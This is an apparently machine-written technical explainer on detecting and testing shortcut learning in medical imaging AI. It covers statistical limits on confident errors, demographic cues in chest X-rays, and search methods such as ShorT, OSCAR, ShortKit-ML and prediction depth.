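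The error rate was three times as high in the conflicting cases, where its upper limit is 14.8%, but the sample was too small to distinguish such a difference from chance. A developer might still report the non-significant result as evidence that the drain has no effect. With even fewer conflicting cases, a non-significant result would be more likely and the upper limit would be higher, so a rule that passes models when the difference is not significant rewards small samples.

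The opposite can happen in a very large sample. If a model makes ten confident errors in 10,000 conflicting cases and none in 10,000 aligned ones, the difference is highly significant, with a probability of about 0.1% under Fisher's test. But the upper limit on the rate of confident errors in conflicting cases is only 0.17%, so the model would pass a test that tolerates a rate of 1%, even though it makes more confident errors when the cue conflicts.

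Fisher's test can give evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the drain caused it. Edited pairs are better suited to testing whether the drain was the cause, but they need a different calculation because each patient's two results are not independent.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the result changes. Suppose a tester edits the drain out of X-rays of 200 pneumothorax patients. The model becomes confidently wrong on nine of them and stops being confidently wrong on one. If the edit had no systematic effect, each of the ten changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that at least nine of the ten would be new confident errors is then about 1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

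The 190 pairs without a change do not affect this probability. The one-sided probability can fall below 5% only if at least five pairs change, and if exactly five change, all must change in the same direction. A non-significant McNemar result therefore does not mean that the model has passed, and neither does a non-significant Fisher result. To set a limit, the tester can divide the nine new confident errors by all 200 patients, which gives a rate of 4.5%, with an upper limit of 7.7%.

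### Testing several cues

A developer who wants to claim that a model passes for every cue on a list, such as drains, text markers and scanner type, can test each cue at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. The claim is false if the model's true rate is too high for at least one cue, and the chance that the model passes the test for that cue is at most 5%. Adding cues to the list doesn't raise this limit, because the model must pass every test.

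Requiring a model to pass every test makes good models fail more often. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is only 35%. Larger samples fix this by raising a good model's chance of passing each test.

If a tester searches a list of 20 cues for any that cause trouble, using Fisher's test at the 5% level on each, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64% even when none of the cues has an effect. With a Bonferroni correction, the tester divides 5% by 20 and regards a difference as significant only if its probability is below 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, even if the cues are related, but it makes real shortcuts harder to detect. The tester can use a looser standard when following up each suspicious cue on new patients.

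The correction also applies when a developer tests 20 versions of a model and selects one that passes. Each bad version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so at least one will probably pass if the versions differ enough.

### Can a developer pass by rescaling the scores?

A developer can remove confident errors without changing what the model has learned. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. If that number is 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. The calibrated drain-reader described above would then have no confident answers at a threshold of 0.9, and so no confident errors, but it would still be wrong in all 50 conflicting cases.

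Rescaling may still make the product safer. If doctors review all uncertain cases, they now get a chance to correct those 50 errors. But they also have to review the other 950 cases, so the hospital loses most of the benefit of the software. Passing the test this way is evidence of how the product behaves at a given threshold, but it doesn't show that the model ignores drains.

The tester can keep this kind of rescaling from affecting the result by fixing the share of cases that count as confident, rather than a score cutoff. For instance, the tester could use a separate sample to find the threshold that makes 60% of answers confident, then apply that threshold in the test. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of cases by confidence, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note, so the threshold moves with the scores and the same cases count as confident before and after.

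Even then, a model could rely on the drain only when it is uncertain, and the count of confident errors would not include the resulting mistakes. The slope of the accuracy line does reflect them, because it depends on every wrong diagnosis, whatever the model's confidence. Temperature scaling does not change the slope, since it never moves a score across 0.5.

### Missed cancers in breast screening

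Such limits can be used in breast screening. Most screening mammograms show no cancer, so a hospital could save time if software dismissed the most clearly normal ones without a radiologist reading them. Missing a cancer this way is much like a confident error, because no one checks the image.

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, developed a training method for this purpose. After each round of training, the software recalculates the dismissal threshold, and the next round penalises the model for cancer images that score below the threshold or only slightly above it. For the final evaluation, the researchers combined all images from each screening examination into a single case. They chose a threshold on 20% of the cases, aiming to keep at least 98% of cancers for the radiologist, then applied it once to the other 80% and calculated a one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson limit.

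The evaluation set from Newfoundland and Labrador had 4,797 cases, including 119 cancers. The method dismissed 19.7% of the cases, with an upper limit of 0.70% on the share of cancers among them. These figures correspond to one cancer among about 947 dismissed cases. On a second dataset, from the United States and Australia, the method dismissed 14.3% of cases with a limit of 1.06%, while a network trained in the standard way dismissed 7.0% with a limit of 2.37%.

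The limit of 0.70% refers to dismissed cases, not to women with cancer. One of the 119 cancers was missed, which is 0.8%, and the 99% upper limit for that share is about 5.4%. Both limits come from the same missed cancer, but the second is much higher because the data contain so few cancers. Shafie and colleagues state that their limit does not describe the proportion of all cancers missed.

Their main results also combine predictions from five models, each tested on the fifth of the data left out of its training. The limit therefore describes the training method more than any single model that a hospital could install. In a separate experiment, they trained one model on the US and Australian data, chose a new threshold using some of the Canadian cases, and then tested the model on the Canadian data. It dismissed 13.0% of cases with a limit of 1.06%.

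These limits don't test for shortcuts. A missed cancer counts the same whether the software missed it because it was faint or because the image came from a scanner associated with healthy women. To test for the scanner shortcut, the researchers would have to repeat the calculation using only women with cancer whose images came from that scanner. Even if all 119 cancers in the Canadian evaluation set were such cases and the software dismissed none of them, the 95% upper limit on the share dismissed would be 2.5%.

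*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) may be the published work most similar to the shortcut test. It uses audits of 50 and 200 cases to calculate an upper bound on the error for each way of altering several planted shortcuts. The bounds can be loose. For one shortcut, the true error was 32.5% and the bound was 50.7%. The test for confident errors uses standard statistical methods, but no published test is known to combine them in exactly this way for shortcuts in diagnostic imaging, and no regulator is known to prescribe such a test.

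## What if the suspected cue is also medically relevant?

A chest drain is a sign of treatment, so a model has no good reason to use it when looking for an untreated pneumothorax. Age and sex, by contrast, change the real risk of many diseases, and a network can read both from an X-ray. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that removing such information can make a model worse at its clinical task. But a model that relies on it too heavily will do badly on unusual patients, such as men with breast cancer.

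Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that when an attribute causes disease, a model's reliance on it should match the size of that effect. Suppose ageing raises the rate of a disease from 10% in younger patients to 40% in older ones. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3, so if two X-rays look equally suspicious, the older patient's odds should be six times the younger patient's. A model that makes them 20 times as high exaggerates the effect of age, so it will raise too many false alarms in older patients and miss too many cases in younger ones. Even the factor of six would be wrong at a hospital where both groups have the same rate of disease, perhaps because the hospital only sees younger patients who already have symptoms.

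For attributes that are also medically relevant, Brown and colleagues redefine a shortcut as an influence that affects the model's fairness without considerably improving its performance. The user has to decide how much improvement is considerable.

### One gap, three explanations

Suppose a model examines 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 86% of its alarms are correct in men but only 50% in women. At least three different situations would produce these figures:

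| Group | Patients with the disease | Cases found | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 360 (90%) | 60 (10% of the healthy) | 86% |
| Women, if the disease is rarer | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (10%) | 50% |
| Women, if their images are poorer | 400 | 240 (60%) | 240 (40%) | 50% |
| Women, if the model uses sex as a shortcut | 400 | 400 (100%) | 400 (67%) | 50% |

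If the disease is simply rarer in women, the model works equally well for both sexes. Poor images cause more misses and more false alarms. A model that treats being a woman as a sign of disease finds every case but also flags two thirds of the healthy women.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate distinguish the three situations here, but a difference in disease rates can also raise a whole group's scores without any shortcut. A well-calibrated model gives higher scores to a group with more disease, so larger shares of both its sick and its healthy patients cross the decision threshold. When disease rates differ, a developer usually has to choose between equal error rates and equally good calibration. In Yang and colleagues' models for recognising X-rays without any abnormality, smaller gaps in error rates between age groups went with larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85).

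### Demographic information in chest X-rays

Two findings started the debate about demographic shortcuts. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models more often wrongly declared female, young or Black patients healthy. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) then showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. Body build did not explain this, since body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index.

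To check whether a model uses race to diagnose disease, researchers usually freeze the trained model, replace its final layer and train the new layer to predict race. If that works, the model's internal features contain information about race, but this does not show that the model uses that information in its diagnosis. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains that the original final layer may combine the same features with different weights, so that race has no effect on the diagnosis.

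Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how far apart the two can be. They used 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital and six networks trained on other data. For each of 24 patient attributes, they removed the part of the networks' features that a linear formula could predict from the attribute. They then retrained the final layer to detect ten findings and measured the loss of AUC:

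| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most strongly but hardly relied on it. They relied most on heart failure, and generally relied more on attributes that were more strongly associated with the findings. The removal of sex information was incomplete, since a small neural network could still recognise sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97. However, a nonlinear removal method ranked five representative attributes in the same order of importance.

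### Shortcut testing step by step

Brown and colleagues' method, called ShorT, changes how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether its unfairness changes too. For age, it works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the disease model that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Train both outputs together, but multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor makes these layers encode age more strongly. A negative factor reverses the signal and pushes them to discard age. Zero gives the ordinary disease model.
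3. Repeat the training with 25 different factors and five random seeds for each, which produces 125 models.
4. Freeze each model and train a new final layer to predict age. The smaller its average error in years, the more strongly the model encodes age.
5. Measure how unfair each model's diagnoses are.
6. Exclude models that diagnose poorly (an AUC below 0.8 in the main experiments) and calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness among the rest.

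If the model uses age as a shortcut, its unfairness should increase when it encodes age more strongly and decrease when it encodes age more weakly. If the encoding is incidental, changing its strength should have no systematic effect on unfairness.

To measure unfairness in step 5, Brown and colleagues fitted two curves showing the chance of a positive result at each age, one for sick patients and one for healthy patients. They averaged the steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether each rose or fell. A value of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive result change by about 10% per decade of age.

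The test works only if the factors in step 2 change the encoding over a wide range. On the NIH archive, a network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years. The ordinary model for detecting fluid around the lung had an error of 11.9 years, so it had picked up some information about age without being trained to. The errors of the 125 retrained models covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

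### Results for X-rays and skin photographs

Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original NIH data, on a version in which they had strengthened the association between age and fluid, and on a balanced version. They also tested for race in a model that detects enlarged hearts on CheXpert images, and for age in a model that classifies skin conditions. A positive correlation in the table means that models with a stronger encoding were less fair:

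| Diagnosis (attribute) | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of encoding and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung (age), original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lung (age), strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lung (age), balanced | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart (race) | not applicable | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
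| Acne (age) | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The three results for fluid follow the strength of the association, as they should if the test works. Measuring only how much the models encoded age would have been misleading. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data were almost perfectly fair, with the odds of a positive result changing by 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the strengthened data.

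Some of the retrained models were fairer than the ordinary one at detecting enlarged hearts and just as accurate, so race was not needed for the diagnosis. On the original data, weakening the encoding of age made the models slightly fairer but less accurate at detecting fluid. Some of the ordinary model's use of age may therefore have been legitimate, although reversing the training signal could also have damaged features unrelated to age.

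For acne, shortcut learning did not seem to explain the unfairness. The model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive for acne in older patients, yet changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as that a condition may look different in some groups, or that some groups may have poorer labels and images. If acne looks different in older patients, a developer would do better to collect more examples of acne in those patients than to remove information about age.

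That negative result is weaker evidence than it appears. The correlation for acne, 0.18, is only slightly smaller than the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The p-value also depends on how many models the tester trains. With twice as many models and the same correlation, it would have fallen from 0.07 to about 0.01, changing the verdict. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength.

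### How much of the racial gap is due to shortcuts?

Differences between the patient groups explain part of the gap in error rates. Glocker and colleagues report that Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients. In the Boston data, 16% of Black patients' X-rays showed fluid around the lung, compared with 27% of White patients'. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to even out such differences, the gaps shrank but did not vanish. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarizes this work more optimistically, describing the gaps as tending to disappear after such corrections and racial shortcut learning as minor, if it occurs at all.

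In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues compared how 117 chest X-ray models performed across racial groups within each of two US hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly between the groups at either hospital. The false positive rate differed significantly for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. When they pooled patients from all hospitals, AUC differed significantly for 40 models, probably because the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions.

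This pattern is expected when one group's scores are higher overall. A shortcut could cause it, but so could real differences in disease or in how the hospital takes the images. The pattern appeared even when the image features came from a network with random weights, although the final layer was still trained on the diagnoses. The AUC results also do not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. At one hospital, a typical test could detect only AUC differences above about 0.08, and the median observed difference was 0.06.

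Such a shift in scores may also explain why Brown and colleagues found a racial shortcut while Kim and colleagues found that race hardly mattered. Brown and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, which change when a whole group's scores move up or down, while Kim and colleagues measured AUC, which may barely change.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports an experiment that erased the linear information about age, sex and race from the features of two networks. Before erasure, with one network, the share of sick patients whom the model classified as healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher among those under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered the AUC by about 0.02. With the other network, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The effect on the gap between Black and White patients was inconclusive.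 These results come from three training runs per network.

### Do fairness corrections work at new hospitals?

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. Some of the methods give more weight to disadvantaged groups, and others remove demographic information from the model's features. On new images from the same hospital, these corrections could close the gaps between groups with little loss of AUC. For enlarged hearts, for instance, ordinary training had left a 20-percentage-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults.

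The team then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for fluid and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

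Using a model at a new hospital can create a gap in error rates between groups if the change affects one group more than another. One of the models, trained on CheXpert, classified sick men and women as healthy about equally often on CheXpert images. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model using data from only one hospital. Among models with an acceptable AUC, choosing the one that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps between demographic groups at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. However, they warn against removing demographic information when the attribute is a direct cause of the disease.

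### Can ShorT support certification?

A manufacturer with a legal duty to look for bias could use ShorT during development, because it has the training data, the labels for age or race, and the means to retrain the model 125 times. A hospital or an outside assessor usually has none of these.

Even when the manufacturer runs the test, the result describes a way of training rather than the product, because the correlation is calculated across all 125 models and the version for sale is at most one of them. A significant correlation is therefore a good reason to change the data or the training method, but the lack of one does not show that the version hospitals will use is free of the shortcut.

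An assessor can test that version without retraining it. For example, the assessor can measure its sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration by age group at several hospitals, or vary how strongly age and disease are correlated in the test set.

Retraining models for ShorT may also produce one that is fairer than the original and just as accurate, as happened with enlarged hearts. The manufacturer can sell that model instead. Brown and colleagues recommend removing its second output first, so that nobody can misuse it to infer a patient's age or race. The new model then needs its own tests before it goes on sale.

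## Can a shortcut that nobody has named be found?

A shortcut that nobody has named can sometimes be found, but no search covers every kind. Someone has to suspect a cue before they can vary it, edit it out of images or run ShorT on it. Most search methods relax this requirement only in part, because they still need a type of cue to look for or a recorded patient attribute such as sex. Prediction depth needs neither. It identifies images that a network classifies unusually early in its layers, but a person still has to work out which cue those images share.

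### Shortcut detectives

Before training a diagnostic model on a dataset, a developer can check whether the diseased and healthy images differ in some way unrelated to disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, did this with "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one type of cue. They built detectives for image contrast and sharpness, both of which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing.

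The contrast detector is a network trained on 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The X-rays were split at random into two halves, the contrast of one half was altered, and the network learned to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease and the split was random, contrast was the only useful difference between the halves. The sharpness detector was trained the same way.

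Each detective then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months, so their images should not differ in contrast or sharpness. In the first test, a detective should therefore separate the two groups no better than chance, and the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.56 across five network designs. In the second test, the researchers added the cue to all the positive images or all the negative ones, and every detective separated the two groups perfectly. "Certified" here means only that a detective passed both tests, and no regulator was involved.

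Zhang and colleagues ran the certified detectives on four other COVID-19 collections, and on a mixture of real X-rays and synthetic ones from an image generator. The table gives the AUC for separating positive from negative images, or real from synthetic ones. An AUC far below 0.5 is as suspicious as one far above it, because it also means the groups differ, but in the opposite direction.

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
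|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, pooled from several sources) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 Spanish hospitals) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real and synthetic X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 |

They flagged COVIDx and cleared the three collections below it. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the cleared collections. A model trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections. The COVIDx model failed to generalise, although other cues in that collection may have contributed. The result for synthetic images is a warning for anyone who tests models with generated X-rays, because a network can recognise those images by their contrast alone.

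The table makes the line between flagged and cleared look firmer than it is. Zhang and colleagues state that an AUC significantly different from 0.5 indicates a shortcut. By that rule they should also have flagged the Spanish collection, where the contrast detective's confidence interval was 0.55 to 0.57. They evidently judged such a small difference harmless, which is reasonable, but a tester should fix the cut-off in advance. The exam with a planted cue is fairly easy because it uses the same alteration as the training, so a perfect score does not guarantee that a detective will recognise every natural difference in contrast.

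### Why heat maps are weak evidence

Developers who search a trained model for shortcuts, rather than its data, often start with a heat map of the image regions that influenced its output. If the map highlights a hospital tag instead of the bone, they seem to have found a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well this works on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

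In one study, researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They classified a model as a shortcut model if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

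Heat maps could reveal a shortcut model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew which cue to look for and the image contained it, but they worked less well for blur. A developer who does not know about the tag may only look at images without one. On such images, none of the methods could conclusively tell a shortcut model from a normal one. Heat maps also raised false alarms, suggesting that normal models relied on a cue they did not use.

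Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some saw heat maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts could not detect them with any of the methods. Among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method measures a model's sensitivity to a feature the user has already named, so it does not search for unknown cues.

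*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view. It proposes a common way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some of them may be effective. But even an accurate heat map only shows where the model is responding to something, without showing what that is. If a map highlights the lung, the model may be responding to a pneumothorax or to scanner noise over the lung.

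### OSCAR: comparing heat maps across models

OSCAR replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison of heat maps from three models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced the method, which needs a recorded attribute, such as sex, and training data in which the attribute can be balanced. It then looks for the parts of the image through which that attribute affects the diagnosis. For fluid around the lung and sex, it works as follows:

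1. Take the model under test and train two more. The baseline model detects fluid but learns from data in which fluid is equally common in both sexes. The attribute model predicts sex.
2. Make a heat map from each of the three models for every test image.
3. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions in each map from most to least important.
4. For each model, take the median rank of every region over all test images. This gives one ranking per model for the whole dataset.
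5. Use linear regression to remove whatever the baseline model's ranking can explain from the other two rankings, then correlate what is left. This is a partial correlation. A high value means that the tested model and the attribute model emphasise the same regions, beyond what detecting fluid would require.
6. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times and recalculate the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

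The researchers tested OSCAR on models that had very probably learned a shortcut. In 9,950 of the 10,000 chest X-rays used for training, the patient's sex correctly predicted whether fluid was present. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the image was divided. For Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain MRI, it was 0.89. When they raised the share of training X-rays that broke this pattern between sex and fluid from 0.5% to 40% in steps, the correlation fell towards zero, as it should if it tracks the model's reliance on sex.

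As a further check, the researchers reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had identified and measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst. On photographs of faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute, one network's accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, one network's accuracy rose from 26% to 30% and the other's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the features associated with sex may be spread over much of an X-ray, but the X-ray results are still weaker evidence than the face results that OSCAR had found the right regions.

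The p-values may be too small. Neighbouring regions of a heat map usually have similar values, and shuffling destroys this similarity, so the shuffled rankings may agree less often than two smooth but unrelated maps would. OSCAR also requires images in which the anatomy is roughly aligned, and heat maps that reflect what the model uses. Comparing with a baseline model guards against some misleading patterns, but it cannot correct a poor heat map.

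### Grouping images by shared regions

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the OSCAR comparison to each image separately. This gives two maps per image, one of regions shared with the attribute model and one of regions shared with the baseline model. An algorithm then sorts images with similar pairs of maps into "shortcut groups". The main version uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, so an image can belong partly to several groups.

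They tested the method on chest X-rays, microscope images of lymph nodes, skin photographs, faces and birds, after creating a strong association between label and attribute in each training set. In one of the face groups, the model was wrong about nine of the ten most typical images. Most of them showed blond men, who were rare in the training set. In the chest X-rays, the regions shared with the attribute model were mainly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those shared with the baseline model were in the lungs.

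Achara and colleagues tested whether the groups could predict errors. They formed the groups on half of the test images, calculated each group's error rate, and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. In every dataset, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with these images, although a group may have many errors because its cases are difficult rather than because the model uses a shortcut.

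Accuracy usually fell further when Achara and colleagues covered the regions shared with the baseline model than when they covered random ones, so the model needed those regions. Covering the suspected shortcut regions affected accuracy less. It narrowed the gap between patient groups for chest X-rays but widened it for lymph nodes. They do not consider these tests conclusive, because a covered image is unfamiliar to the model.

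### ShortKit-ML: searching internal representations

A network converts each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers from which its last layer calculates the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents software of the same name that searches these lists for information about a recorded attribute. The software needs the embeddings, the diagnoses and the attribute labels, but not the network itself. One detector trains a simple classifier to predict the attribute, another looks for clusters of patients, and others compare the attribute's two groups of patients number by number. Each detector returns a yes or no, and the software counts how many agree.

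Cajas and colleagues tested 12 detectors on artificial embeddings with a known answer. They shifted a few of the numbers between two groups of patients by a chosen amount, measured in standard deviations. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients and embeddings of 128 numbers:

| Size of shift | Detectors that found something | Alarm if at least 7 must agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing to find) | 3 or 4 | no |
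| 0.2 | 5 | no |
| 0.5 | 7 or 8 | yes |
| 0.8 or more | 8 | yes |

Requiring seven detectors to agree avoided all false alarms but missed the smallest shift every time. The rule amounts to requiring agreement from four of five detectors, because only five gave answers that depended on the data. Of the others, three fired even when there was nothing to find, and four never fired because they rely on information about training or predictions that artificial embeddings do not contain.

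On real chest X-rays from CheXpert, six to eight of 13 detectors found information about sex in the embeddings, depending on the network. Three of the 13 always give a positive result. Of the other ten, three to five found the information. The two of those ten that had reliably found the smallest artificial shift never gave a positive result on the X-rays. Real embeddings evidently encode sex differently from the artificial ones, so the success rates in the table may not apply to them.

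Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct alarm shows only that the embeddings encode the attribute, not that the model uses it. In the OSCAR experiments, a simple classifier recognised sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the features of a network trained on strongly unbalanced X-rays. The AUC was almost the same, 0.91, for a network trained on balanced data, even though that network was much more accurate in its worst group.

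### Prediction depth: answers settled too early

The early layers of a network respond to simple features such as edges and patches, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. A difficult diagnosis should therefore take many layers. If the network reaches the diagnosis after only a few, it may be using a feature that is easier to detect than the disease. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to search for shortcuts without needing labels for them.

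At each layer, the software compares an image with a sample of training images and finds those that the layer represents most similarly. The diagnoses of these nearest neighbours give a provisional answer for that layer. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the answer stays the same until the end:

depth(x) = the smallest k such that answerₖ(x) = answerᵢ(x) for every layer i > k.

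The developer plots the depths of many images and looks for a peak in the early layers.

The method worked on a planted shortcut. Murali and colleagues trained a network on handwritten Japanese characters with a white patch whose position revealed the character. The average depth was 1.1 layers, compared with 5.3 for a network trained without patches. On images without the patch, the network trained with patches was right about 8% of the time, compared with about 98% for the other network. Heat maps of the first layer showed that the network trained with patches was responding to the patch.

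They then tried two chest X-ray collections that drew their diseased and healthy cases largely from different sources. One was a COVID-19 collection built the same way as DeGrave and colleagues' collection. In both, a 121-layer network settled many images within its first four layers. For pneumothorax in the NIH archive, the early peaks were smaller but still visible. The average depth was 53 when all the pneumothorax patients had a chest drain and 75 when none did. The AUC was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without, close to what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. The early peaks appeared after the first pass through the training data, so a developer could stop and investigate before training further.

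Murali and colleagues use prediction depth to look only for cues that are easier to learn than the disease, since they argue that harder ones do little damage. In one experiment, they joined two pictures into a single image, with one as the cue and the other as the intended task. When the cue was harder than the task, the network remained at least 98% accurate after they blanked out the cue. When the cue was easier, accuracy usually fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Which cues are easy also depends on the network. One design learned to use the position of a white patch, while another could not because it does not take position into account.

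However, a shortcut does not have to show up in early layers. The small squares that Boland and colleagues planted caused overconfidence mainly in later layers. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, that the depth at which a shortcut appears is related to its visual complexity. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning is spread over the whole network. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the cue, and late layers by losing the features that the task requires.

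An early peak can also occur without a shortcut, because some disease is easy to see. A model might need few layers to recognise a very large pneumothorax, for example. Murali and colleagues set no numerical limit for a suspicious peak, so the developer has to judge whether it is too early for the task and then use heat maps to guess which cue the model used.

### False alarms and fresh data

A broad search tests many candidates, and most of them will not be shortcuts. Suppose a developer examines 200 cues, five of which the model uses as shortcuts. If the search detects 80% of the shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other cues, it will flag four shortcuts and about ten harmless cues. Fewer than a third of its alarms will be correct. The false-alarm rate may also be much higher than 5%. Three of Cajas and colleagues' detectors always raised an alarm, which the team discovered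 only by testing them on data with no shortcuts to find.

A candidate shortcut can only be confirmed on images that were not used to find it. If a model is wrong about 10% of images for reasons unrelated to any cue, and 1,000 test images are sorted at random into 20 groups of 50, the worst group will have an error rate of about 19% on average by chance alone. If a developer then notices that many of that group's images contain a text marker, the marker will look like a shortcut. On new images with the same marker, the error rate should be about 10%. Achara and colleagues avoided this problem by forming their groups on one half of the images and measuring errors on the other.

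Before confirming a candidate, someone has to describe it as a cue that people can recognise. Descriptions such as "images settled by layer 4" or "the lower left corner" are not enough. A radiologist should also check that the cue is not a sign of the disease. The tester can then label the cue in patients not used in the search, and either compare the model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting cases or edit the cue in their images. If the developer follows up all 14 alarms in this way, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an average of about 0.5 of the ten harmless cues will be flagged again.

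### What does a search that finds nothing show?

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a particular kind of shortcut only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model uses a text marker. The search detects 90% of such shortcuts and raises a false alarm in 5% of models without one. If it stays silent, the probability falls to about 4%:

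0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04.

Now suppose the shortcut is scanner noise, which the search cannot detect. The search will still raise an alarm 5% of the time by chance, whether or not the model uses the noise. A search with no alarm is then equally likely in both cases, so the probability that the model uses the noise stays at 30%.

The published methods have each detected only certain kinds of cue:

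| Search | What it has detected | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut detectives | Differences in contrast and sharpness | Any other cue, such as a text marker |
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Regions associated with a recorded attribute | Cues unrelated to that attribute |
| ShortKit-ML, seven detectors agreeing | Artificial shifts of 0.5 standard deviations or more | Weaker shifts and unrecorded attributes |
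| Prediction depth | Cues that settle the answer in early layers | Cues that appear in later layers |

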